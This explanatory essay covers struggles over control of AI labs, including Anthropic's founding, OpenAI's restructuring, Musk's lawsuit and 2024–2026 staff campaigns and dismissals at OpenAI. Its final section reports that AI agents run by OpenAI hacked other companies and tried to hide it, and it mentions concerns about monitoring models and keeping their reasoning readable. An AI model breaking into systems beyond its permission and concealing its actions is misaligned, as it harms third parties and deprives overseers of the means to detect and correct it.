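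Anthropic's founders reply that powerful AI was coming anyway. The company argues in its 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* that much of the important safety research requires the most capable models, so people who care about safety need to build them. Dario Amodei adds that a careful lab that succeeds can start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices. In September 2023, for example, Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards for more capable models. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024.

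The dates fit this argument but don't establish it, because the British government was also asking labs to publish safety policies in the autumn of 2023. Competition has also weakened safety commitments. Time magazine reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its promise to stop training more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told the magazine that stopping alone would not help anyone if competitors kept going. His point is reasonable, but it means the founders escaped Altman's authority but still had to respond to what OpenAI and others did.

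The disagreement depends mostly on how fast AI would have developed without Anthropic. Google and Meta already had large language models, so some kind of race was likely. If other labs were about to release chatbots anyway, Anthropic brought the race forward by perhaps a few months and gave safety researchers a leading lab. If OpenAI would otherwise have waited much longer to release one, Anthropic brought the race forward by more. The Atlantic's report supports the critics on the timing of one product, but nobody can measure the effect on the whole industry. The founders have the stronger case on power, because they had little prospect of controlling OpenAI and gained control of their own lab.

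### The cases side by side

| Case | Who held the votes | Trigger | Staff | Investors or owners | Exit available | Result after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Basket, 2014 | Arthur S.'s side, 50.5% | Family feud | Stopped work for Arthur T. | Split | Customers used other shops | Arthur T. in charge |
| Uber, 2017 | No one person; five investors had about 40% | Scandals | Over 1,000 petitioned for Kalanick | Leading investors against him | Private shares were hard to sell | New chief executive in charge |
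| OpenAI breakaway, 2020–21 | OpenAI's board | Distrust and disagreement over direction | A group left together | New investors funded the group | A company of their own | Altman ran OpenAI; the group ran Anthropic |
| DeepMind, to 2021 | Alphabet | Founders wanted independence | Founders led the attempt | Owner refused | Resignation, without models or computing | Still part of Alphabet |
| OpenAI, 2023 | The nonprofit's directors | Distrust of Altman | 97% signed for Altman | For Altman | Jobs at Microsoft | Altman in charge |
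| Stability AI, 2024 | Mostaque, by his account | Lack of cash | Leading researchers left | Some wanted him out | Researchers could found a competitor | New chief executive in charge |
| Market Basket, 2025 | Three sisters, about 60% | Dispute over oversight | Mostly kept working | Majority against Arthur T. | Customers could leave, but stayed | Arthur T. still out at the end of 2025 |
| Thinking Machines, 2026 | Murati | Dispute over direction | Several left | No public revolt | Jobs at OpenAI | Too early |
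| Nvidia, 2026 | Ordinary shareholders | Security inquiry and reported affairs | Thousands reportedly wanted Huang back | Many wanted him back | Shareholders could sell | Too early; Huang returned in 11 days |

The press mostly covers the dramatic cases, as it does with staff petitions, so readers can use the table to identify conditions that may matter but not to estimate how likely a dismissed leader is to return.

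The people with the legal power to decide usually got their way. They failed at Market Basket in 2014, at OpenAI in 2023 and at Nvidia. In each case, holding out was quickly becoming more damaging, and a powerful outsider or a buyer had offered a way to end the dispute. Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, Arthur T. offered $1.5 billion, and the US government offered assurances about security. Kalanick had some loyal employees but none of these advantages, and the investors who might have rescued him were asking him to go.

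A united staff helped but was not always necessary. Nvidia's board gave way because shareholders could sell at once and the president could telephone the directors, although there was no sign that most employees were about to leave. Investors in a private lab can't drive the price down so quickly, so a threat by staff probably matters more there. Once Anthropic and OpenAI both have listed shares, a board that dismisses either chief executive will have to watch the share price as well as resignations.

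Stability AI is the clearest exception to the rule that votes protect a leader, since Mostaque left while he still held a majority of the votes. A founder with a majority can defeat a motion but still needs money for computing and researchers who are willing to stay. A founder with enough money can survive a walkout that would otherwise end their leadership. The departures from Thinking Machines were damaging too, but Murati had recently raised $2 billion and could hire replacements.

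## Contests before courts and regulators: the fight over OpenAI's restructuring

Usually only shareholders can legally challenge a private company's leaders. OpenAI was an exception because a charity controlled it. A charity's directors must use its assets for its stated purpose, so people with no votes could argue that OpenAI's leaders would break the law by taking control away from the charity. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made this argument in private in 2025, and OpenAI agreed to keep the charity in control. Elon Musk made the same argument in court and lost in May 2026.

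### Who can take a charity to court

OpenAI's founders wrote in its 2015 certificate of incorporation that it was "not organized for the private gain of any person". A charity like this can own or sell a business, but its directors may not abandon its charitable purpose or let insiders take the value of its assets for themselves. The people it is supposed to help may be too large and vague a group to sue, so public officials enforce that purpose. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general also has powers over OpenAI because it operates and holds assets there.

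Anyone other than an attorney general first needs standing to sue. California's Supreme Court ruled in 1964 that trustees and others with a special interest in a charitable trust could sue, partly because officials cannot watch over every charity. The judges still wanted to protect charities from harassment by the public. In 2005 a California appeal court let a donor sue the UCLA Foundation, which had accepted money for a professorship in heart and chest surgery but had not hired anyone qualified to fill it.

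A donor's rights depend on what the gift was for. Money for a hospital's general purposes is an ordinary gift, but money for the hospital's medical research can create a charitable trust, whose terms the donor may be able to enforce. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million without a written agreement. He relied on emails to show that he gave it on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and share its technology openly. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that he had standing to enforce this alleged trust, first in *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) and again in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

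But Musk could not sue on the nonprofit's behalf over self-dealing. California law reserves those suits for the attorney general, the charity and its members, its current directors and officers, and relators, who are private people authorised by the attorney general. Musk had left the board in 2018. He applied to become a relator, but California's attorney general refused, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). A director who resigns from a charity's board after losing an argument therefore gives up a director's right to bring such a suit.

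### The founders' dispute of 2017 and 2018

Musk's lawsuit grew out of an earlier contest for control. He and Altman were OpenAI's co-chairs, and Musk was one of its largest donors, giving $5 million a quarter. By 2017 the founders had concluded that building AGI would take more money than a charity could raise, so they discussed a for-profit company. Altman and Musk competed to be chief executive, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In emails that later became evidence, Musk proposed that he control the new company at first and predicted that this would change quickly. Ilya Sutskever replied on 20 September 2017 that the proposal could leave Musk with absolute control over AGI. He also asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to Altman.

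Musk wrote the same day that this was "the final straw". He said the others could either start something of their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they committed to stay. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Greg Brockman sent a similar assurance.

Brockman was less sure in his private notes, which Musk called a diary. The judge's 2026 order quotes them at length. In September he described the talks as "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. He thought accepting Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose" as well as the economics. In early November, he and Sutskever told Musk they wanted to raise money for the nonprofit. Brockman then wrote that they really wanted a "b-corp", a for-profit company with a public purpose. He noted that if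 they were creating one three months later, "then it was a lie". He also wrote that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

These notes are strong evidence that Brockman's assurances did not match what he wanted, because he wrote them at the time and had no reason to make himself look bad. They are weaker evidence of a settled plan to deceive, since he was still undecided. Musk wasn't simply defending the nonprofit either. He had insisted during the talks that OpenAI remain philanthropic, but in February 2018 he suggested attaching it to Tesla, which would serve as its "cash cow".

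Musk resigned from the board on 20 February 2018. He had threatened to withdraw money and received assurances, but not control. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns, and that July Microsoft, a richer backer than Musk, agreed to invest $1 billion. Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, had wondered in 2018 whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. Musk had stopped his quarterly donations by then, but he kept paying the office rent until September 2020.

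OpenAI moved all of its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the subsidiary. This left the nonprofit mainly with control over the subsidiary and a claim on any profits above the caps.

### The plan to end the nonprofit's control

By February 2022, Altman had shared plans with Microsoft that included removing the nonprofit from formal control. The idea became public in September 2024, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October. That December, OpenAI said a public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would own shares in it and fund charitable work in fields such as health care and education. OpenAI argued that it needed a more conventional structure to raise enough money.

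Some critics focused on the price. The Markup (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen estimated that control alone was worth at least $30 billion and wanted California to investigate how much a for-profit OpenAI should pay for it.

In November 2024, Musk asked the federal court to block the conversion. On 10 February 2025, the week after the hearing, he and a group of investors offered $97.375 billion for all of OpenAI's assets. It was the only attempt in the dispute to buy control outright. A charity's directors shouldn't sell its assets cheaply, so an outside offer could make it harder for them to accept a lower price from the company's own investors. OpenAI's board rejected the bid.

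The bid also weakened Musk's case, because he was trying to buy the assets while asking a judge to stop OpenAI from transferring them. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the bid undermined his claim of irreparable harm. OpenAI accused him of making a "sham bid" to disrupt its fundraising, and in August she let OpenAI pursue that accusation as a counterclaim, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025).

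On 4 March the judge refused to block the conversion, calling Musk's chance of success a "toss-up". But she offered an early trial and agreed that using the public's money to turn a nonprofit into a for-profit does irreparable harm. OpenAI could continue with its plan, but a court might later undo it.

Three groups of critics then acted within two weeks of each other. On 9 April a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions". On 11 April twelve former employees submitted a brief in Musk's case, arguing that OpenAI had used the nonprofit's control to recruit and reassure staff, and that ending that control would violate the mission. Later that month Not For Private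 Gain published an open letter asking both attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in control. Its signers included ten former OpenAI employees, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and Oliver Hart, an economist who helped develop the property-rights theory of the firm.

On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all.

### Why OpenAI changed its plan

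OpenAI changed course within two weeks of the open letter, which suggests that the campaigners had some influence, but Jennings had been reviewing the plan for almost seven months by then. The Delaware Department of Justice credited "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general and did not mention the petitions. OpenAI credited discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general's offices. Both explanations suited the people giving them, because officials like to take credit and OpenAI presumably preferred to be seen listening to civic leaders than giving way to Musk or a judge.

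OpenAI also had commercial reasons to compromise. SoftBank had made part of its investment conditional on a restructuring, so a long fight with two states could have cost OpenAI billions. OpenAI could still give investors ordinary shares with no cap on their profits while the nonprofit kept control, so it conceded less than it appeared to.

The attorneys general's power to object was probably necessary. Without it, OpenAI could have ignored the letters much as boards ignore non-binding shareholder proposals. It is harder to tell how much the campaign added. The former employees gave officials first-hand evidence of what OpenAI had promised its staff, and the prominent signers would have made it embarrassing to approve the original plan. But officials who were already sceptical might have insisted on nonprofit control anyway. Records of their talks could help settle this by showing whether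 the two offices were still willing in March 2025 to let OpenAI pay for control. If they were, the campaign deserves much of the credit, but it deserves little if they had already ruled that out.

### What the critics asked for and what they got

OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, after both attorneys general agreed not to object.

| What critics wanted | What the October 2025 deal provided |
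|---|---|
| The nonprofit stays in control | It appoints the company's directors and can remove them |
| A nonprofit board independent of the company | At least two of its directors, including the safety committee's chair, must stay off the company's board |
| The mission comes before profit | Only on safety and security; on other matters directors also weigh shareholders' interests |
| Limits on investors' profits | None; OpenAI dropped the caps |
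| Fair payment if the nonprofit gives up control | The nonprofit kept control and received about 26% of the company |
| No conversion to an ordinary share structure | The conversion went ahead |

On paper, the critics got their main demand, which was nonprofit control of the company. Weissman, in an article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called that control "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. This overlooks November 2023, when the nonprofit's directors tried to do something close to that, but their failure is a different reason to doubt that the control would hold in a crisis.

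The loss of the caps matters less because they were already generous and getting looser. Investors could take more than $250 billion before the nonprofit received the remaining profits. Microsoft's limit on the $10 billion it agreed to invest in 2023 started at $60 billion and was due to rise by 20% a year from January 2025, reaching about $179 billion by 2030. In exchange for giving up the caps, the nonprofit got shares worth about $130 billion, at the $500 billion valuation given in Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). Whether that was a good trade depends on how profitable OpenAI becomes. If it earns enough to pass even the loosest caps, the nonprofit may have given up most of the value.

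The attorneys general also got continuing oversight. Under the agreement with California Attorney General (2025), the nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a weakening of its own special shares. The attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review these changes. Senior company staff must be available to meet his office every quarter, and the company must publish a report on its mission at least once a year. Neither side can end the agreement alone. A committee of the nonprofit's board can also stop the release of a model.

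Critics thought the deal was full of loopholes, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), and some of the terms are weak. Advance notice gives the attorney general time to object or sue but no automatic veto. The company's own board decides which of its directors count as independent. Bonta had reasons besides safety to reach a deal. The deal's first term is OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters in California, and its introduction mentions thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in benefits to the state's economy.

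The approvals made Musk's position harder. OpenAI (2026) reminded the judge that in 2024 he had urged the court to block the conversion partly because the attorneys general had not approved it. After they approved it, his lawyer Marc Toberoff said that they could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct" (Bloomberg, *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring*, 2025). OpenAI replied in court filings that Musk was trying to "usurp" the states' authority (Swift, *OpenAI says Musk seeks to usurp states' authority over for-profit transition*, 2025).

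### Musk v. Altman

Musk had filed his federal lawsuit on 5 August 2024, after withdrawing a similar one from a state court. He expanded it that November to 26 claims. At trial, the jury had to consider only whether Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and whether Microsoft had helped them breach the trust. Gonzalez Rogers had left the antitrust claims for a possible second phase.

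Musk wanted the court to remove Altman from the board and undo the 2025 restructuring. He also wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to turn over to OpenAI's nonprofit as much as $134 billion, according to The Next Web, or $150 billion, according to Goldman. Even a complete victory would not have put Musk in charge, because the nonprofit's directors would presumably have chosen Altman's successor. But it would have removed Altman, which the board failed to do in 2023.

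The jurors heard 11 days of evidence in April and May 2026. Brockman, who had wondered in 2017 how to make $1 billion, testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had wanted a for-profit company under his own control and had sued only after founding a competitor. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), the judge made clear early on that she did not want a debate about the dangers of AI. Protesters raised those dangers outside the courthouse instead.

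The case depended on when Musk knew, or should have known, about the alleged wrong. If that was before the cut-off date for a claim, he had sued too late. According to The American Bazaar, the cut-offs for the three claims were 5 August 2021, 5 August 2022 and 14 November 2021. The first two fall exactly three and two years before Musk sued, and the third falls three years before he added Microsoft to the case.

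Much of the evidence supported this. Altman sent Musk a term sheet for the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. Musk didn't reply to either, but that March he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the subsidiary. In September 2020 he complained publicly that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and had not told him how much it had moved out of the nonprofit, and that he understood the full extent only when Microsoft was making its $10 billion investment. This argument was reasonable, and in January the judge had found it strong enough for a trial, but on 18 May the jurors unanimously rejected it after deliberating for less than two hours.

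The jury was advisory, so its verdict did not bind the judge. In American federal courts, people who sue for ordinary damages usually have a right to a jury, but judges decide whether to undo a transaction, remove a director or enforce a trust, though they can ask a jury for its view of the facts. Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict the same day and said the evidence for it was strong enough that she had been ready to dismiss the claims "on the spot".

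The verdict form reproduced by The Decoder (2026) shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing, so nobody has ruled on whether Musk's gifts created a trust or whether Altman and Brockman breached it. Whether donors can challenge a conversion like OpenAI's has been partly answered, though The Next Web described the question as unanswered. Gonzalez Rogers ruled twice before the trial that Musk had standing, but other courts don't have to follow her, and no appeal court has reviewed those rulings.

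Musk immediately said he would appeal, accusing the judge of handing out a "free license to loot charities". By early December 2026, there was no public report that he had filed an appeal. He may have to wait, because a party can normally appeal only after the trial court has dealt with every claim. A July order could lead to the judge considering his antitrust claims, according to Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*. These claims do not look promising. Gonzalez Rogers remarked after the verdict that there was "a lot of competition" in the industry, according to Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*. An appeal on the charity claims would also be difficult, because appeal courts seldom overturn findings of fact, such as when someone learned something.

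### Why the attorneys general got further than Musk

Musk and the attorneys general both relied on the principle that OpenAI's leaders could not take a charity's assets for private gain. But Musk spent much of 2025 and early 2026 arguing about whether he was entitled to sue, while the officials' authority was clear. California also gives its attorney general ten years to bring a case over charitable assets, compared with three for Musk's claim about the trust.

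The two attorneys general's biggest advantage was probably that they acted before the deal closed, when OpenAI was willing to make concessions to keep them from objecting. By the time of the trial, Musk was asking a judge to reverse a transaction that investors had relied on for six months. He also owned a competitor and had bid for the assets himself, so OpenAI could dismiss his concern for the charity as a commercial tactic, which it could not easily do with the attorneys general.

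They also asked for less, since neither tried to remove Altman or any other director. Their success therefore does not show that a regulator could win control of a lab. A regulator who demanded a new chief executive might have met the same resistance as the directors did in 2023, and would have had to prove misconduct in court if OpenAI refused.

Unlike private bargaining, Musk's lawsuit made Brockman's notes, Sutskever's deposition and Altman's text messages public, so future directors, investors or officials could use them. But a safety-motivated faction with little money would still do better to take its evidence to an attorney general before a deal closes than to sue afterwards, because officials can demand documents and do not need to prove standing.

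OpenAI's stock market listing, expected in 2027, may be the first serious test of the officials' continuing powers. The company cannot create new shares that carry a vote on directors without the nonprofit's written approval. If investors push for a say in the company that would weaken the nonprofit's rights, California's attorney general will have at least 21 days to decide whether to oppose it.

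## Staff campaigns over safety and politics, 2024 to 2026

A lab's employees write many of its documents and the lab depends on their work, though they can't demand documents as an attorney general can. In November 2023 OpenAI's staff used that dependence to get their chief executive back. Staff campaigns since then, at OpenAI and Anthropic, have been about contracts, political donations and safety work. None of them tried to replace a leader, so they could win concessions at most.

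Much of the evidence about these campaigns consists of leaked messages and public letters. They are a good record of when things happened and what people argued, but weak evidence of motives, because a leader writing to calm angry colleagues will sound as if he has listened to them whether or not they changed his mind.

### Departures, exit agreements and a letter in 2024

Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman and then changed sides, announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI. Jan Leike resigned the same day. They had led the company's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of its computing power, but Leike wrote on 17 May that the team had struggled to get enough and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team that month.

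OpenAI's board formed a safety committee two weeks after the resignations, which may have been partly a response to them. But Leike went to Anthropic, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed him there in August. OpenAI lost people who could have objected from inside, which was the danger Hirschman saw in easy exits.

Some staff kept campaigning after they left. Fortune (2024) reported that two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, that OpenAI's complaints about it "do not seem in good faith". The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

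A campaign over exit agreements had a quicker result. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo had refused to sign and expected to lose his. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat, although Vox found his signature on documents that allowed the company to take shares back. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the promise.

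This was a real concession, but OpenAI gave up little by making it. The company said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and the clause had presumably become an obstacle to hiring.

In June 2024 current and former staff of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". It had 13 signers, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Employees Warn of Advanced AI Dangers* (2024): seven former and four current OpenAI employees, and one former and one current employee of Google DeepMind. All four current OpenAI employees stayed anonymous. The signers argued that AI companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

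They wanted the labs to stop using contracts to silence criticism about risks and to set up an anonymous way of reporting concerns to directors, regulators and outside experts. Their boldest demand was that labs not punish employees who published confidential information about a danger after other channels had failed. This would have let employees decide when to reveal company secrets, and OpenAI did not agree to it.

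Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the signers for giving few details of the recklessness they alleged. The signers could reasonably answer that their confidentiality agreements forbade them to say more. OpenAI's directors had faced the same problem in 2023.

Whistleblowers also complained to the SEC about the contracts, and in August a US senator asked Altman for records of how OpenAI had changed its agreements, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki.

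OpenAI dismissed the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a document with outside researchers for comments, after removing anything sensitive. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said that such discussions were normal at OpenAI and that several dozen former colleagues had confirmed this. thezvi thought it would be even worse if OpenAI did prohibit them. The same disagreement arose again in 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three more people.

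### Greg Brockman's political gifts

In 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that has opposed candidates who want strict regulation of AI. A super PAC is an American political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. The couple also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, and were its largest donors that year, according to Everything-PR News' *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026).

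Leading the Future had announced that the Brockmans would give it $50 million in all. In February 2026 it told The New York Times that the second $25 million would arrive by the end of March (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation to an AI super PAC*). OpenAI employees began complaining about the gifts that month. Some thought the company's leaders were trying to block AI regulation.

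In May, employees took their complaints to Chris Lehane, who had advised Altman during the 2023 crisis and now ran OpenAI's global affairs team. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that one employee described the meeting as tense. Staff pressed OpenAI to clarify its relationship with the super PAC. They had reason to be suspicious, because Lehane had advised on setting it up.

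The relationship was unclear even to people working for the group. On 3 May Nathan Leamer, who ran an affiliate called Build American AI, told Transformer by text message that OpenAI was one of his four funders. He later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say". OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that the company had ever given money. Leamer may have meant OpenAI's president when he named the company, which is the confusion the employees were worried about.

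*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, previewed a public statement to staff on 1 June. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI said that no outside political group spoke for it. It described the Brockmans' support for Leading the Future as personal, and said that it did not direct the group or have "visibility into their operations". It also said that it had never donated to a super PAC or a political candidate.

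Some employees were pleased with the statement, including two who commented under their own names. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, welcomed it and said he disliked much of what he had heard about Leading the Future. Shantanu Jain, another technical researcher, pointed out that staff could now show the statement to people who worked in Congress.

But OpenAI had promised nothing about Brockman's own money, and the discussion went on for ten days on the company's internal Slack. Meanwhile, Build American AI admitted that one of its contractors was behind several fake accounts on X, the kind of tactic OpenAI had just condemned in its statement.

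On 11 June Brockman wrote to staff that he felt terrible about how the super PAC kept reflecting on the company and distracting people. He said that he and Anna had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". He did not announce the decision publicly, and The New York Times first reported it on 30 September, when half of the $50 million was still unpaid.

His wording left him free to give later. *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*, written by the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網 after The New York Times' report, describes a $25 million gift by the couple to Leading the Future. This may be the 2025 gift. If it was a new one, the concession to employees lasted only a few months.

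In July some employees also agreed to give over $200,000 of their own money in total to a competing super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance, according to Stan. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found that the biggest donors among OpenAI's staff had given hundreds of thousands of dollars to Alex Bores and groups supporting him. Bores, a congressional candidate in New York, defended states' right to regulate AI, and Leading the Future had spent millions against him.

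The pooled $200,000 was less than 1% of what the Brockmans had withheld, so persuading one donor to stop changed the balance of money far more than founding a rival fund did. Leading the Future still had $50 million from the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

### Did the employees change his mind?

The timing suggests that pressure from employees contributed to Brockman's reversal. He wrote to them ten days after a statement that had not addressed their main worry, and one reason he gave for his regret was that they had been distracted. According to Lovely's headline, the employees forced him to back down. The Guardrails Alliance said that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had caused the reversal, but it raised money from the same employees and had an interest in saying so.

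Brockman had his own doubts. He told The Wall Street Journal in May that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions. The second gift had missed its March deadline before the tense meeting with Lehane, and it was more than two months late when Brockman wrote his message. He may have lost enthusiasm first and then told staff what they wanted to hear. But employees had started complaining in February, so their complaints could also explain the missed deadline.

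Customers were a third source of pressure. By 17 June, a boycott campaign called QuitGPT was claiming that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel ChatGPT. The number is weak evidence of lost revenue, because a pledge takes seconds to make and the campaign counted the pledges itself. It may still have worried executives.

Staff pressure probably explains why Brockman made the decision clear in June, but it is a weaker explanation for why the money had not arrived by then. Messages between the Brockmans and Leading the Future from early 2026 would be much better evidence than anything he wrote to employees. If he was already telling the group in March that he might not pay, the employees deserve less credit.

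The concession was easy for Brockman to make. He kept $25 million, less than a tenth of 1% of the value of his stake in OpenAI, along with his job and his authority. In August he told Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, that her time at OpenAI was coming to an end, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*.

A change in OpenAI's lobbying may have mattered more. Employees had objected to the company's support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. In the following weeks, OpenAI dropped its support and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315. Build American AI also endorsed SB 315 after it passed. Transformer established the order of these events, but OpenAI might have had other reasons to change sides, such as wanting acceptable state laws to serve as a model for a federal law.

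### Three dismissals in October 2026

Over the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running hacked into other companies and tried to hide what they had done. OpenAI let researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the worst case. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, 394 of them at OpenAI, had already signed a letter in July calling for slower development so that safety work could catch up.

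Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October, and OpenAI immediately said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). They gave their own accounts a week later.

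| Person | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, by their account | Their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR's investigation | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules |
| Mikita Balesni | Tests of whether models follow human intentions; talks with other labs | Talking too much to outside safety groups | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and senior people knew about the talks |
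| Jasmine Wang | Co-led a programme on making the case that a model is safe | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes |

Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said he got no details and nothing in writing. Balesni called the reasons a pretext. Wang said colleagues were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three.

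OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that each of the fired employees had broken its policies more than once, and that the problems went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It did not say publicly which rules they had broken or what information they had mishandled.

According to reports later in October, OpenAI had checked the three researchers' personal phones and found that they used disappearing messages in Signal, an encrypted chat app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that the company suspected them of leaking model designs. The researchers said they had never shared confidential information outside the company.

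Disappearing messages prove little either way, because a security-minded researcher with nothing to hide would use them, as would someone passing on secrets. They also destroy the record that might have settled the matter. OpenAI had other reasons to worry about leaks that autumn. The Information had published an article on 1 September about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, and police had arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room.

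The researchers denied being the source of the article and pointed out that it had damaged their project. They were trying to get several labs to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read, and a leak about one lab's plans would make the others less willing to talk. This is a persuasive argument that they had little motive to leak, but it doesn't show who the source was.

OpenAI and the researchers both accept that at least Korbak and Balesni talked a great deal to outsiders, and that OpenAI objected to some of it. They disagree about whether the rules forbade those conversations at the time. The researchers say that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was making policy as it went along, and that Balesni checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. OpenAI could test the claim about its policy by publishing the dates of the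 rules and messages, with the secrets removed. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether the dismissals were justified or were reprisals.

### The letter of 8 October

Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the board's safety committee and two internal advisory groups. They asked OpenAI to carry out Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They also asked it to keep its models' reasoning readable and to tell staff clearly how they could work with outside safety groups. They did not ask for their jobs back or for anyone to resign.

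They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end or restrict METR's work. They also wrote that colleagues had become afraid to speak, and closed with the words staff had posted in support of Altman in 2023, "OpenAI is nothing without its people".

OpenAI answered the next day that it agreed with the recommendations and was still committed to outside evaluators. An unnamed research leader had already told staff the same in an internal memo, which OpenAI gave to NPR. The company could easily agree because the researchers had mostly asked it to do what it had already promised.

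The effect on the people who stayed is harder to judge. The three had presumably heard from sympathetic colleagues, who were the most likely to be frightened. A drop in safety papers written with outsiders, or in concerns raised internally, would be better evidence of a chilling effect, but only OpenAI has the figures on internal concerns.

### Lawmakers and outside assessors

Members of Congress had been pressing OpenAI for months before the dismissals. On 2 September, Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, called the company's answers about the hacking "insufficient" because it had not released the logs he asked for. A week later, Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator, told Altman he was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing.

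On 29 October Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the three researchers. They wanted OpenAI to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place and to promise not to dismiss employees who shared safety information. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that the members asked 11 sets of questions, including what the researchers had shared and with whom, and gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer. No public reply had appeared by early December.

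The lawmakers also cited a report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the worst incident, that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly in tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so models could ship on time. OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered Casar in August. Congress learned of them from the press, which suggests how much Congress depends on insiders to disclose such problems.

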